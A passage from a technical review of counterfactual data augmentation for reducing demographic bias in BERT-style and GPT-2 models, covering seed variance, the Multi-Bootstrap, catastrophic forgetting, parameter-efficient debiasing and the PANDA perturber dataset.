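CDA worked best where the test used the same kind of words as the swap list. The score on DisCo Terms, which come from the same source as the list, fell from 1.0 to 0.1. The score on DisCo Names, which uses first names that were not on the list, barely changed. CDA also did not reduce the slope on Bias-in-Bios, the only one of these tests that uses real text and the closest to a practical application. Webster and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result because they found errors in the dataset's labels. They also point out that a model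 could encode differences in how people describe men and women and still classify both equally well.

ALBERT gave a similar picture on the tasks and a different one on DisCo:

| ALBERT Large | Public model | Dropout added | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference correlation (Winogender) | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.12 |
| Sentence-similarity correlation (STS-B) | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |
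| Bias-in-Bios slope | 0.36 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
| DisCo, Names | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| DisCo, Terms | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Coreference F1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| STS-B correlation with human ratings | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bias-in-Bios accuracy | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Both treatments made ALBERT's DisCo scores slightly worse but cut its coreference correlation by more than half. Judged only by DisCo, the intrinsic test, CDA would have seemed to fail on ALBERT.

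The performance figures are reassuring, but they cover only one GLUE task, STS-B, so they don't show whether swapping harms other kinds of language understanding.

### Overcorrection and swapped names

During development, Webster and colleagues also tried one-sided CDA, in which they trained the public models further on the swapped sentences alone. This moved the correlations more than two-sided CDA did, but sometimes past zero, so that the models tended to link an occupation with whichever gender is rarer in it. The researchers give no figures for these runs and used two-sided CDA for their main results.

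No swap list can cover every word that signals gender, so a separate experiment tested whether the effect spreads to words not on the list. The researchers swapped only first names beginning with A to M, continued pretraining a public BERT Large for 100,000 steps on the original and swapped sentences, and then applied DisCo to names beginning with N to Z. The replacement name had the same gender as the original, the opposite gender or a random one, depending on the version of the experiment.

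| Replacement name | DisCo, names A–M | DisCo, names N–Z | DisCo, Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (public model) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Same gender | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Opposite gender | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Random gender | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

With random replacements, the score fell by 69% for the swapped names and by 20% for the names that were not swapped. Webster and colleagues infer that CDA weakens a context's link with the concept of gender as well as its links with particular names.

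The other rows give reason to doubt this explanation. If a context always had a female name, the original and its copy together contain equal numbers of male and female names after an opposite-gender swap. Three-quarters of the names are female after a random swap, and all of them are after a same-gender swap. If balance explained the improvement, opposite-gender swaps should have worked best and same-gender swaps should have had no effect. Instead, the two performed almost identically, and random swaps beat both. Part of the improvement must therefore have another cause, perhaps the extra training or the mixing of each name's individual associations. Each row also comes from a single model, so the fall from 2.5 to 2.0 on the untouched names could be chance.

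### Whether fine-tuning brings the correlations back

Fine-tuning data also contain gender imbalances, so a model could learn from them the gender correlations that CDA had kept out. Webster and colleagues measured performance and gender correlation in the three versions of BERT Large during fine-tuning on STS-B. The correlation generally rose as the models learned the task, but it stayed lower in the CDA and dropout models than in the public one. They describe this as resistance to relearning.

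They then froze some of the model's 24 layers, so fine-tuning could change only the rest. The CDA model performed as well as the public one no matter how many layers they froze, and its correlation remained the lowest of the three. The dropout model lost accuracy when they froze most of the layers, which suggests the higher dropout had removed some useful information along with the gender correlations.

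This evidence comes from one task and one pretrained model per treatment. On Bias-in-Bios, by contrast, the CDA model's slope was no lower than the public model's after fine-tuning on real biographies. Later studies also disagree about whether such gains survive fine-tuning.

### Twenty-five seeds of BERT

The seed of a pretraining run determines the network's initial random weights and the order in which it processes the text. Most researchers work with a single public copy of BERT, so they can't tell whether a result reflects the training method or chance in that one run. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 copies of BERT Base, the version with about 110 million weights, using the same text and settings but a different seed each time. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

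They then trained two more sets of 25 models on Webster and colleagues' swapped data. For the first set, they trained each ordinary model for another 50,000 steps, 2.5% of the two million it had already had. For the second, they pretrained new models from scratch for two million steps.

To measure bias, they froze each pretrained model, trained five small coreference systems on top of it, and tested those systems on the Winogender sentences. The bias score is the same Winogender correlation that Webster and colleagues used.

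| Models (25 of each) | Bias correlation | Winogender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.423 | 0.626 |
| Ordinary BERT plus 50,000 CDA steps | 0.261 | 0.623 |
| BERT pretrained on CDA data from scratch | 0.192 | 0.622 |

The extra steps produced a statistically significant reduction of 0.162 in the correlation (p = 0.001). Pretraining from scratch reduced it by a further 0.064, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.132). The extra steps therefore achieved about 70% of the total reduction with far less training than pretraining from scratch.

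Pretraining from scratch may still add to the reduction. A p-value of 0.132 for a difference of 0.064 implies a standard error of about 0.057, so the true added reduction could be as large as 0.18, more than the extra steps achieved, or the method could be slightly worse. Sellam and colleagues report no test of the from-scratch models against ordinary BERT. If the standard error is similar, that difference of 0.23 is about four standard errors, too large to be chance.

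The study included no models trained for 50,000 more steps on ordinary text, so some of the reduction might come from the additional training. The from-scratch models had at most 20 hidden words to predict in each sequence, compared with 80 for ordinary BERT, so the swapped text was not the only difference between them.

Accuracy on the Winogender coreference sentences hardly changed. Each sentence offers two people the pronoun could refer to, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and none of the models did much better than that. As with the coreference system of 2018, swapping reduced the models' reliance on the stereotype without making them better at finding the right answer. Sellam and colleagues published GLUE scores only for the ordinary models, so their results don't show whether swapping affected performance on GLUE.

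### The Multi-Bootstrap

Chance enters these averages twice. Another 25 seeds would have given slightly different models, and another 60 occupations would have given a slightly different test. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both at once. An ordinary bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. Theirs draws from the seeds and the test items separately. To compare ordinary BERT with the models that had extra CDA steps, it works like this:

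1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, putting each one back after drawing it. Some seeds will come up several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 in the test in the same way.
3. For each seed drawn, calculate the bias correlation on those occupations before and after the CDA steps, averaging over the five coreference systems.
4. Subtract the "before" figure from the "after" figure and average the differences over the seeds.
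5. Repeat all this 1,000 times.

Each round produces one estimate of the effect:

$$\hat\delta^{*}=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25}\left[r_{\text{after}}(S_j^{*})-r_{\text{before}}(S_j^{*})\right]$$

where $S_j^{*}$ is the j-th seed drawn and r is the bias correlation on the occupations drawn. The spread of the 1,000 estimates shows how uncertain the result is. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the correlation did not fall, so p = 0.001 means that this happened in about one round in a thousand.

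Every model with extra CDA steps began as one of the ordinary models, so the comparison is paired. If a seed happened to produce a very biased model, that affects both figures and largely cancels out. The models pretrained from scratch have no such partners, so the procedure draws the seeds for each set independently, which leaves more uncertainty.

It matters that both seeds and occupations are resampled. When Sellam and colleagues resampled only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the added gain from pretraining from scratch appeared highly significant (p = 0.005). Resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053. Many papers would have reported the first figure as a clear success. Their proof of the method covers only scores that are simple averages, such as accuracy, which excludes correlations. Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for other well-behaved measures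 but did not prove it.

### What one model of each kind can show

The bias correlation of ordinary BERT ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. After the extra CDA steps, it ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. Because the ranges overlap, comparing one model from each set could have shown a large reduction, no change or an increase in bias.

Some of that spread comes from training the coreference systems, but most comes from pretraining. Sellam and colleagues averaged the scores for each pretraining seed and found that the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the 0.05 expected if the seed made no difference. They also trained 25 coreference systems on each of five seeds. One seed averaged 0.571 and another 0.368, although both models had identical training text. That gap of 0.203 is larger than the 0.162 change from the CDA steps.

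With a standard deviation of 0.11 for one model, the difference between two independently trained ordinary models has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so they would differ by more than 0.12 over 40% of the time. Webster and colleagues found a drop of 0.12, from 0.37 to 0.25, for coreference in BERT Large. By itself, this result is therefore weak evidence. Detecting an effect of 0.16 reliably without pairing would require about eight models of each kind, and more after accounting for the limited number of occupations.

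Their STS-B result is more convincing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained five copies of BERT Large with different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times per task. The correlation with women's share of each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 on STS-B and from 0.26 to 0.51 on coreference. The CDA model's average of 0.25 on coreference is just below the range for these ordinary models, but its average of 0.06 on STS-B is far below it. The comparison is inexact because the BERT Large models distinguished capital letters and those in the main CDA experiment did not, but seed variation is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

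The same variation makes comparisons between architectures less reliable. *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models* (Webster, 2020), a blog post about the study, reports that the public BERT and ALBERT models are within 1% of each other in accuracy but differ by 26% in their coreference correlation. For texts about people in untypical jobs, it suggests choosing a model with a low correlation score. That is sensible advice for choosing between two finished models, but the 26% difference is weak evidence about whether ALBERT's design causes more bias, because two copies of BERT can differ by more.

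The seeds may differ less in bias than in how they happen to score on poor tests. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found large variation in gender-bias scores among small autoregressive models with ten seeds per size, and they suspect that small benchmarks and badly written items are the cause. On Winogender, Sellam and colleagues found that the gap between the two seeds they compared remained significant after they resampled the occupations (p = 0.009), which suggests a real difference. However, they chose that pair after noticing that one seed stood out from the other four, so the p-value is too low.

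Seeds also affect which occupations a model is biased about. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences about 923 professions. The bias scores for individual professions had a correlation of only about 0.6 between BERT models with different seeds. The scores also kept changing during pretraining long after the models had stopped getting noticeably better at predicting words, so they also depend on when researchers stop training.

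Performance is much more stable. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, pretrained five copies each of BERT Base and BERT Large and gave them both bias tests and GLUE tasks. These are the means and standard deviations across seeds:

| Test | BERT Base | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all categories | 57.1 ± 2.8 | 60.3 ± 1.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 58.2 ± 2.5 | 61.1 ± 1.7 |
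| CrowS-Pairs, race | 54.4 ± 4.7 | 55.9 ± 2.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 68.9 ± 8.0 | 72.2 ± 2.1 |
| StereoSet, all categories | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 59.0 ± 0.7 |
| SST-2 accuracy | 91.2 ± 0.3 | 93.0 ± 0.3 |
| QNLI accuracy | 92.1 ± 0.2 | 92.1 ± 0.3 |
| RTE accuracy | 71.3 ± 1.2 | 76.8 ± 1.8 |

Two ordinary BERT Base models that differ only in seed would typically score about five points apart on the race pairs of CrowS-Pairs. SEAT was even worse, with some tests showing opposite biases in such models. On SST-2 and QNLI, a one-point difference would be unusual. An experiment that compares one model pretrained on swapped text with one ordinary model can therefore detect a modest loss of accuracy on these tasks, but on CrowS-Pairs or Winogender it can miss a real reduction in bias or show one that isn't there.

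## Extra training on swapped text for finished models, 2021–2023

Because pretraining from scratch is expensive, most researchers briefly continued pretraining a finished model on swapped text. Meade and colleagues, who ran the broadest comparison, trained each model for 2,000 steps of 512 text sequences, or about a million sequences in total. This was 0.2% of what Sellam and colleagues used for each of their 25 ordinary BERT models. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) needed only six or seven hours on a single graphics card.

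Experiments that give a finished model extra training on swapped text allow a paired comparison, because both versions of the model come from the same pretraining run. They can't show what the model would have learned if it had been trained on balanced text from the start.

Besides exposing the model to swapped pronouns, the extra phase gives it more training, usually on a single kind of text such as Wikipedia, and sometimes only on sentences that mention people. Any of this could change a bias score or damage the model. Few researchers ran the control needed to isolate the effect of swapping, which means training the same model for the same time on the same sentences without swapping any words.

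### Bias scores after the extra training

Meade and colleagues applied two-sided CDA to a tenth of English Wikipedia and used the resulting text to further train the base versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa and the smallest GPT-2. They made separate models for gender, race and religion. For race and religion, they swapped words among three groups, using triples such as "synagogue, church, mosque". The race list has only six triples, among them "black, white, asian" and "africa, europe, asia", so swapping also changes sentences about colours and continents.

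The table gives each score before and after CDA. The ideal score is 0 for SEAT, reported here as an average absolute effect size, and 50 for the other two tests.

| Model and type of bias | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 0.620 → 0.722 | 60.28 → 59.61 | 57.25 → 56.11 |
| ALBERT, gender | 0.623 → 0.953 | 59.93 → 55.85 | 48.09 → 49.24 |
| RoBERTa, gender | 0.940 → 0.880 | 66.32 → 64.43 | 60.15 → 56.32 |
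| GPT-2, gender | 0.113 → 0.480 | 62.65 → 64.02 | 56.87 → 56.87 |
| BERT, race | 0.620 → 0.569 | 57.03 → 56.73 | 62.33 → 56.70 |
| ALBERT, race | 0.552 → 0.534 | 57.51 → 53.15 | 62.52 → 45.44 |
| RoBERTa, race | 0.307 → 0.322 | 61.67 → 60.95 | 63.57 → 63.76 |
| GPT-2, race | 0.448 → 0.139 | 58.90 → 57.31 | 59.69 → 60.66 |
| BERT, religion | 0.492 → 0.339 | 59.70 → 58.37 | 62.86 → 60.00 |
| ALBERT, religion | 0.431 → 0.309 | 60.32 → 58.70 | 60.00 → 46.67 |
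| RoBERTa, religion | 0.127 → 0.245 | 64.28 → 64.51 | 60.00 → 59.05 |
| GPT-2, religion | 0.376 → 0.138 | 63.26 → 63.55 | 62.86 → 51.43 |

All three scores moved closer to the ideal in only five of the twelve rows, none of them for GPT-2. For gender bias in BERT, the SEAT score got worse while the other two improved slightly. GPT-2 became more stereotyped about gender on StereoSet and less stereotyped about race.

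Many of these changes are tiny. StereoSet has 1,026 fill-in-the-blank gender items, so BERT's fall of 0.67 points amounts to about seven items. When Meade and colleagues repeated the extra phase with three seeds, BERT averaged 59.45 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the fall is at least repeatable for this copy of BERT. The larger fall on the race pairs of CrowS-Pairs, from 62.33 to 56.70, is less certain than its size suggests, because when Xie and Lukasiewicz ran a similar experiment five times from the same copy of BERT, the score had a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

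SEAT showed no significant gender bias in the original GPT-2 on any of its six tests, which Meade and colleagues take as a reason to doubt SEAT. They got their most consistent results with Self-Debias, a method that involves no training. It prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, identifies which words become more likely, and then lowers the probability of those words in normal use.

### When a worse model looks less biased

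Meade and colleagues warn that a model can approach the ideal score on StereoSet just by getting worse at language, which makes it hard to tell whether a method has reduced bias. For example, over three seeds of gender CDA, ALBERT's stereotype score improved from 59.93 to an average of 56.86, but its language modelling score fell from 89.77 to 78.30.

A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement could come from lost ability. Suppose ALBERT had started guessing on a fraction f of the items and stayed the same on the rest. Guessing gives a language modelling score of 50, so

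$$89.77(1-f)+50f=78.30,\qquad f\approx0.29$$

Guessing on 29% of the items would also move the stereotype score to

$$59.93\times0.71+50\times0.29\approx57.1$$

That is almost exactly what happened, so these scores are not evidence that ALBERT lost any bias beyond what it lost along with its ability to model language.

The swapped words probably did not cause the drop in ALBERT's language modelling score. The score fell just as far, to an average of 77.51, when Meade and colleagues trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia sentences with more dropout.

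The other models' language modelling scores fell much less, by 1.1 points for BERT and 0.7 for GPT-2. On WikiText-2, a sample of Wikipedia articles, BERT's pseudo-perplexity improved from 4.47 to 4.10, which Meade and colleagues attribute to its extra training on Wikipedia. GPT-2's perplexity worsened from 30.2 to 35.3 despite the same kind of extra training.

### Forgetting

Meade and colleagues tested language understanding by fine-tuning the gender models on GLUE three times and averaging the results. The last two columns exclude one of the nine GLUE tasks, WNLI, which has only 71 validation questions. Every BERT and GPT-2 model got fewer than half of those questions right.

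| Model | GLUE before | GLUE after CDA | Before, without WNLI | After, without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.7 | 77.5 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| ALBERT | 79.1 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa | 81.3 | 81.0 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| GPT-2 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 78.2 |

The small losses for BERT and RoBERTa come entirely from WNLI. Most of GPT-2's gain comes from CoLA, where its score rose from 29.1 to 37.6. Only ALBERT got worse overall. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever a task requires, and they cite similar findings in *RedditBias* (2021), which tested bias-reduction methods on conversational models.

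Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, found much more damage. Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. The team collected Wikipedia sentences that mention stereotyped professions such as nursing, added gender-swapped copies, and trained RoBERTa Base on the resulting 6.1 gigabytes of text for 100,000 steps. RoBERTa's original pretraining used 160 gigabytes of varied text.

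They also ran the control that most studies lack, training RoBERTa on the same sentences without swapping:

| GLUE task | Original RoBERTa | After unswapped text | After swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.7 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| QNLI | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| QQP | 91.8 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| SST-2 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| CoLA | 64.1 | 40.2 | 38.9 |
| MRPC | 91.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| RTE | 78.4 | 66.4 | 60.2 |
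| STS-B | 90.7 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Average | 86.5 | 81.4 | 80.2 |

The average fell by 6.3 points after extra training on swapped text and by 5.1 points after extra training on unswapped text, so about four-fifths of the drop came from the extra training itself. The largest drops were on CoLA and RTE, which have little fine-tuning data and so depend more on what the model learned in pretraining.

Swapping may have caused the remaining 1.2-point loss. Fatemi and colleagues found a plausible cause in their data. When a sentence contained a rare gendered noun missing from their list, such as "spinster", the program changed the pronoun but not the noun. But they trained only one model on each version of the text, and almost two-thirds of the difference comes from RTE, where 6.2 points is only 17 answers. The control text also lacked the swapped copies, so it probably contained fewer distinct sentences.

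Meade and colleagues gave the same RoBERTa model a similar treatment and found almost no loss. The most obvious difference is the amount of training. Fatemi and colleagues used about 26 million sequences, 25 times as many as Meade and colleagues, and took them all from sentences about professions. Their model's GLUE average dropped to 82.7 after 20,000 steps and 80.2 after 100,000. When they trained BERT for only 10,000 steps, its average fell only from 82.0 to 81.3. They point out that BERT was pretrained on a much smaller corpus that was more like the new text, which would also reduce forgetting.

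### Training only a small part of the model

Several groups froze the finished model's weights so that further training couldn't overwrite them, then used the swapped text to train a few new parameters added to the model.

Fatemi and colleagues call their version GEEP, short for Gender Equality Prompt. It gives each of 303 professions a new, randomly initialized embedding, trains only those embeddings on the swapped text, and uses them whenever a profession is mentioned. This adds about 233,000 parameters to RoBERTa, 0.2% of its size. After 100,000 steps, the GLUE average was 83.3, halfway between the scores of the original model and the model in which every weight could change. After 20,000 steps it was 85.9, 0.6 points below the original.

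Their evidence on bias is harder to interpret. Accuracy on the Winogender coreference sentences rose from 50.9% to 57.3% when they trained all the weights and to 64.5% with GEEP. They treat higher accuracy as a sign of less bias, but the original model scored close to random guessing, and a model can improve at coreference for other reasons. They tested BERT more directly by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "[blank] is a registered nurse". The average gap across the 303 professions fell from 0.44 to 0.16 with full training and to 0.13 with GEEP. They report no bias scores for models trained on unswapped text.

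GEEP's results also make it harder to estimate how much swapping lowers task performance. Its GLUE average was 85.1 with unswapped text, so swapping accounts for 1.8 of the 3.2 points it lost. Most of that difference was on CoLA (59.6 without swapping and 50.5 with it), whereas CoLA hardly differed when all the weights changed. Because the harm shifted between tasks, it is difficult to distinguish from chance, though incorrect pronouns in the training text could well affect CoLA, which tests grammar.

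Xie and Lukasiewicz tried three general-purpose methods on BERT Base and the smallest GPT-2:

- Adapter tuning inserts a small network into each layer. It compresses the layer's 768 numbers to 16, transforms them, expands them again and adds the result to the original.
- Prefix tuning adds 16 trainable vectors to the attention mechanism of every layer, as if there were extra words before the text.
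- Prompt tuning adds 16 trainable vectors only at the input.

The adapters have about 304,000 trainable parameters, less than 0.3% of either model, and prompt tuning has only 12,288. The training text was Wikipedia sentences that mention one of the groups. For race and religion, the researchers replaced each group consistently within a sentence and never replaced two different groups with the same one, so a sentence about a church and a mosque could not become one about two synagogues.

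The results for gender are averages over five runs of the extra training:

| Model and method | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 57.3 | 60.3 | 5.2 |
| BERT, all weights | 56.1 | 56.4 | 5.5 |
| BERT, adapters | 51.7 | 56.0 | 4.9 |
| BERT, prefix tuning | 53.6 | 57.8 | 4.4 |
| BERT, prompt tuning | 57.6 | 58.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2, original | 56.9 | 62.7 | 29.7 |
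| GPT-2, all weights | 55.9 | 61.9 | 81.8 |
| GPT-2, adapters | 52.3 | 60.3 | 35.3 |
| GPT-2, prefix tuning | 54.7 | 61.4 | 31.4 |
| GPT-2, prompt tuning | 54.1 | 61.3 | 30.6 |

Adapters reduced the scores most for both models and avoided most of the damage to GPT-2's perplexity. Prefix and prompt tuning did even less damage. All five runs started from the same public copy of each model, so they don't show whether another copy would respond the same way. On CrowS-Pairs, the adapters' improvement for GPT-2 is a net change of 12 pairs out of 262.

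The results for race and religion were less encouraging. Prompt tuning made BERT far more stereotyped on the 105 religion pairs, raising its score from 62.9 to 83.1. In three of the eight combinations of model, test and type of bias, none of the three methods reduced bias significantly. Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute this to the word lists, which are shorter than the one for gender and contain more ambiguous words. *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation* (2022) also reports that bias in BERT and GPT-2 was no longer significant after adapters were trained on swapped text, except when GPT-2's adapters were trained on Wikipedia.

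Freezing the original weights and training only adapters did not fully protect BERT's factual knowledge. On one set of questions, the correct answer was among its ten most probable words 56.9% of the time before the extra training, 53.7% after training all the weights and 51.7% with adapters. GPT-2 improved slightly on the same questions, from 31.1% to 33.0% after training all the weights and 32.6% with adapters. These figures come from single runs.

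### Swapped text compared with unswapped text

Xie and Lukasiewicz did not train a control model on unswapped text, but they varied the source and length of the swapped text. When they trained all of GPT-2's weights on single Wikipedia sentences, its perplexity rose from 29.7 to 80.5. It rose to 56.5 with Wikipedia passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and to only 38.3 with passages of the same length from OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's original training corpus. The swapping procedure was the same each time, so most of the increase came from the mismatch between the new text and GPT-2's original training text.

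Meade and colleagues' dropout models are close to a control for GPT-2. They trained them for the same number of steps on unswapped Wikipedia sentences and raised dropout only from 10% to 15%:

| GPT-2 | Original | Swapped text | Unswapped text, more dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, gender | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| SEAT, race | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| SEAT, religion | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
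| StereoSet, gender | 62.65 | 64.02 | 63.35 |
| StereoSet, race | 58.90 | 57.31 | 57.50 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 62.86 | 51.43 | 52.38 |
| Perplexity | 30.2 | 35.3 | 37.4 |

The two treatments had nearly the same effect. Training without swapped words produced almost all of the 11-point fall on the religion pairs, CDA's greatest apparent success with GPT-2. Swapping also can't explain most of the rise in the SEAT gender score.

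Swapping does seem to have had an effect of its own on gender bias in the masked models. RoBERTa averaged 63.99 on StereoSet after training on swapped text and 66.24 after training on unswapped text with more dropout, with standard deviations below half a point. BERT averaged 59.45 and 60.27, respectively.

In *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023) studied how CDA interacts with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to conceal whether any particular text was in the data. They also tested CDA alone against a proper control, training a medium-sized GPT-2 on 3.6 million sentences from unpublished novels and other free books, with and without gender swaps. In both cases they froze the original weights and trained only 393,000 new ones.

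| GPT-2 Medium | Original | Unswapped books | Swapped books |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 66.2 | 66.5 | 66.2 |
| SEAT, gender | 0.101 | 0.177 | 0.256 |
| BEC-Pro | 43.7 | 59.1 | 55.1 |
| Perplexity | not reported | 17.8 | 18.0 |
| GLUE average | 56.1 | 60.4 | 61.0 |

BEC-Pro compares sentences such as "This man is a carpenter" and "This woman is a carpenter" and gives the percentage of pairs in which the male version is more probable. Training on the books moved the model from favouring women to favouring men, and swapping reversed about a quarter of that shift. But the score measures overall preference for one gender more than stereotyping, because it combines typically male, typically female and balanced professions. A model that always made carpenters men and nurses women could still score 50.

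Swapping did not visibly harm perplexity or GLUE scores here, but the GLUE comparison is weak. Training so few weights had already reduced the original model's average from 75.9 to 56.1 and its CoLA score almost to zero, so scores could not fall much further on the tasks where Fatemi and colleagues saw the worst forgetting. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) later compared models trained on Wikipedia articles with and without swaps, and found less gender bias in the models trained with swaps, at a similar perplexity.

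The large losses in these experiments (ALBERT's weaker language modelling, GPT-2's higher perplexity and most of RoBERTa's fall on GLUE) therefore came mainly from the extra training. Swapping may have lowered RoBERTa's score by another point or two, but that estimate comes from one model per condition. Some of the apparent reductions in bias also came from the extra training, but Xie and Lukasiewicz never trained on the unswapped sentences, so we can't tell from their results how much. Pretraining from scratch avoids forgetting, but it still needs a control for the duplicated sentences. Trhlik and colleagues added one in 2026.

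## Rewriting text with a trained model: the PANDA dataset and the perturber, 2022

Word lists caused much of the bad grammar in the swapped text of the earlier experiments. In 2022, Qian and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, replaced the lists with a trained model called the perturber. They paid people to rewrite nearly 100,000 passages by hand, trained the perturber to imitate them, and used it to rewrite the corpus on which they pretrained a new model, FairBERTa. The perturber writes better English than rule-based tools. It also alters historical figures, for example by changing Queen Victoria to King Victor, and nobody appears to have measured how pretraining on such changes affects a model's factual accuracy.

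### How crowdworkers built PANDA

PANDA (Perturbation Augmentation NLP Dataset) contains 98,583 passages, each paired with a rewrite. The originals come from Wikipedia, free books, film reviews, and datasets for question answering and logical inference. To find passages about people, Qian and colleagues used a list of 785 demographic terms and software that recognises names.

Over five months, 524 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, processed the passages in three stages, with a different worker at each stage:

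1. The first worker marks the words that reveal someone's gender, race or age.
2. The second chooses an attribute for each marked word from a menu, such as "woman" for "she".
3. The third receives the passage, one marked word and a target attribute, and rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible.

In one task, the third worker has to rewrite "king james had a daughter of his second wife" so that the king is a woman. The words "james" and "his" should change too, but "wife" should stay. The instructions forbid changing other people's gender to match, because turning "she saw her husband" into "he saw his wife" would assume that all couples are heterosexual.

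| Axis | Share of rewrites | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 70.0% | man; woman; non-binary or unspecified |
| Race or ethnicity | 14.7% | Asian; Black; Hispanic; Native American, including Alaska Natives; Pacific Islander, including Hawaiians; white |
| Age | 14.6% | child (under 18); young (18–44); middle-aged (45–64); senior (65 and over); adult of unspecified age |

Most of the rewrites change gender, because English pronouns are very common and show gender but not race or age. The attributes within each axis are roughly balanced, so there are only about 2,400 rewrites for each racial group. Words such as "surgeon" and "pink" stay unchanged because the method is meant to break their correlation with gender.

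When several workers rewrote the same passage, they chose the same word in about 95% of positions and produced identical rewrites about 74% of the time. The first figure overstates their agreement, because most words in a passage don't need to change.

### Errors in the human rewrites

Four experts audited a random sample of 300 rewrites, with two experts checking each one. Qian and colleagues counted a problem if either expert reported it. They also give the rate at which the two experts agreed, from which one can calculate how often both reported the same problem:

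| Problem | Reported by at least one expert | Reported by both |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the real world changed | 44.7% | 18.7% |
| Rewrite incomplete or incorrect | 25.7% | 9.7% |
| Unsuitable word marked in the first stage | 18.7% | 6.7% |
| Typos or unnatural wording | 18.0% | 5.3% |
| Passage wrongly left unchanged | 3.7% | 0.3% |

Qian and colleagues judge the data to be of relatively high quality and consider many of the flagged rewrites usable. The most common error in the second row was failing to change some of the words that refer to the chosen person. In a passage about the young Charles Darwin, for example, a worker wrote "In her second year he neglected his medical studies". Rewriting with word lists produces the same kind of mistake, and a model can learn it from training examples. In *FairFlow* (2024), Tokpo and Calders found that a rewriter trained on faulty word swaps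 reproduced their faults.

The team removed 43 offensive rewrites that created new racial slurs or cast historically oppressed groups as oppressors. They searched for these by hand because an automatic toxicity classifier mostly flagged passages with explicit themes that were not harmful to any group. They expect that other offensive examples remain.

### How the perturber works

The perturber is a version of BART, a model that takes in a whole passage and generates a new one word by word. It has 406 million parameters. Its input consists of the word to change, the target attribute, a separator and the passage. From the human rewrites it learns the probability of a rewritten passage y given the original passage x, the chosen word w and the target attribute a:

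$$P(y\mid x,w,a)=\prod_{t}P(y_t\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1},x,w,a)$$

Unlike a word list, the perturber uses the entire original passage to choose each new word. It can therefore distinguish a white person from a white shirt, choose whether to replace "her" with "him" or "his", and track references to the same person across several sentences.

In one published example, the task was to make an eleven-year-old narrator a young adult. The human worker changed the age to eighteen but left the narrator competing with "most boys my age". The perturber changed the age to twenty and "boys" to "men". In another example, however, it produced "A 'Asian Austin Powers'", with the wrong article, an error that Qian and colleagues criticise in rule-based tools.

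The perturber also corrects spelling and capitalization unrelated to demographics. A model pretrained on its output might therefore perform better partly because the text is cleaner. Trhlik and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the small performance gain they saw from pretraining small models on perturbed text in 2026.

### Rewriting a whole corpus

To rewrite a corpus, the algorithm chooses one demographic word in each passage at random. Considering only gender, it would treat the sentence "Maria told her grandson that she was tired" as follows:

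1. Find the listed words. "Maria", "her" and "she" refer to a woman, and "grandson" refers to a man.
2. Pair each word with every gender attribute other than its own. Four words with two alternatives each give eight pairs.
3. Draw one pair at random, with equal probabilities. Suppose it is "she" and "man".
4. Run the perturber on the sentence with that pair, which should give "Mario told his grandson that he was tired".
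5. Put the new sentence in place of the old one, so that the corpus keeps its size.

Six of the eight pairs change Maria and two change the grandson, so the algorithm tends to change whoever the text mentions most. It leaves passages without a listed word unchanged. For FairBERTa, Qian and colleagues used passages of 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, and changed one person in each.

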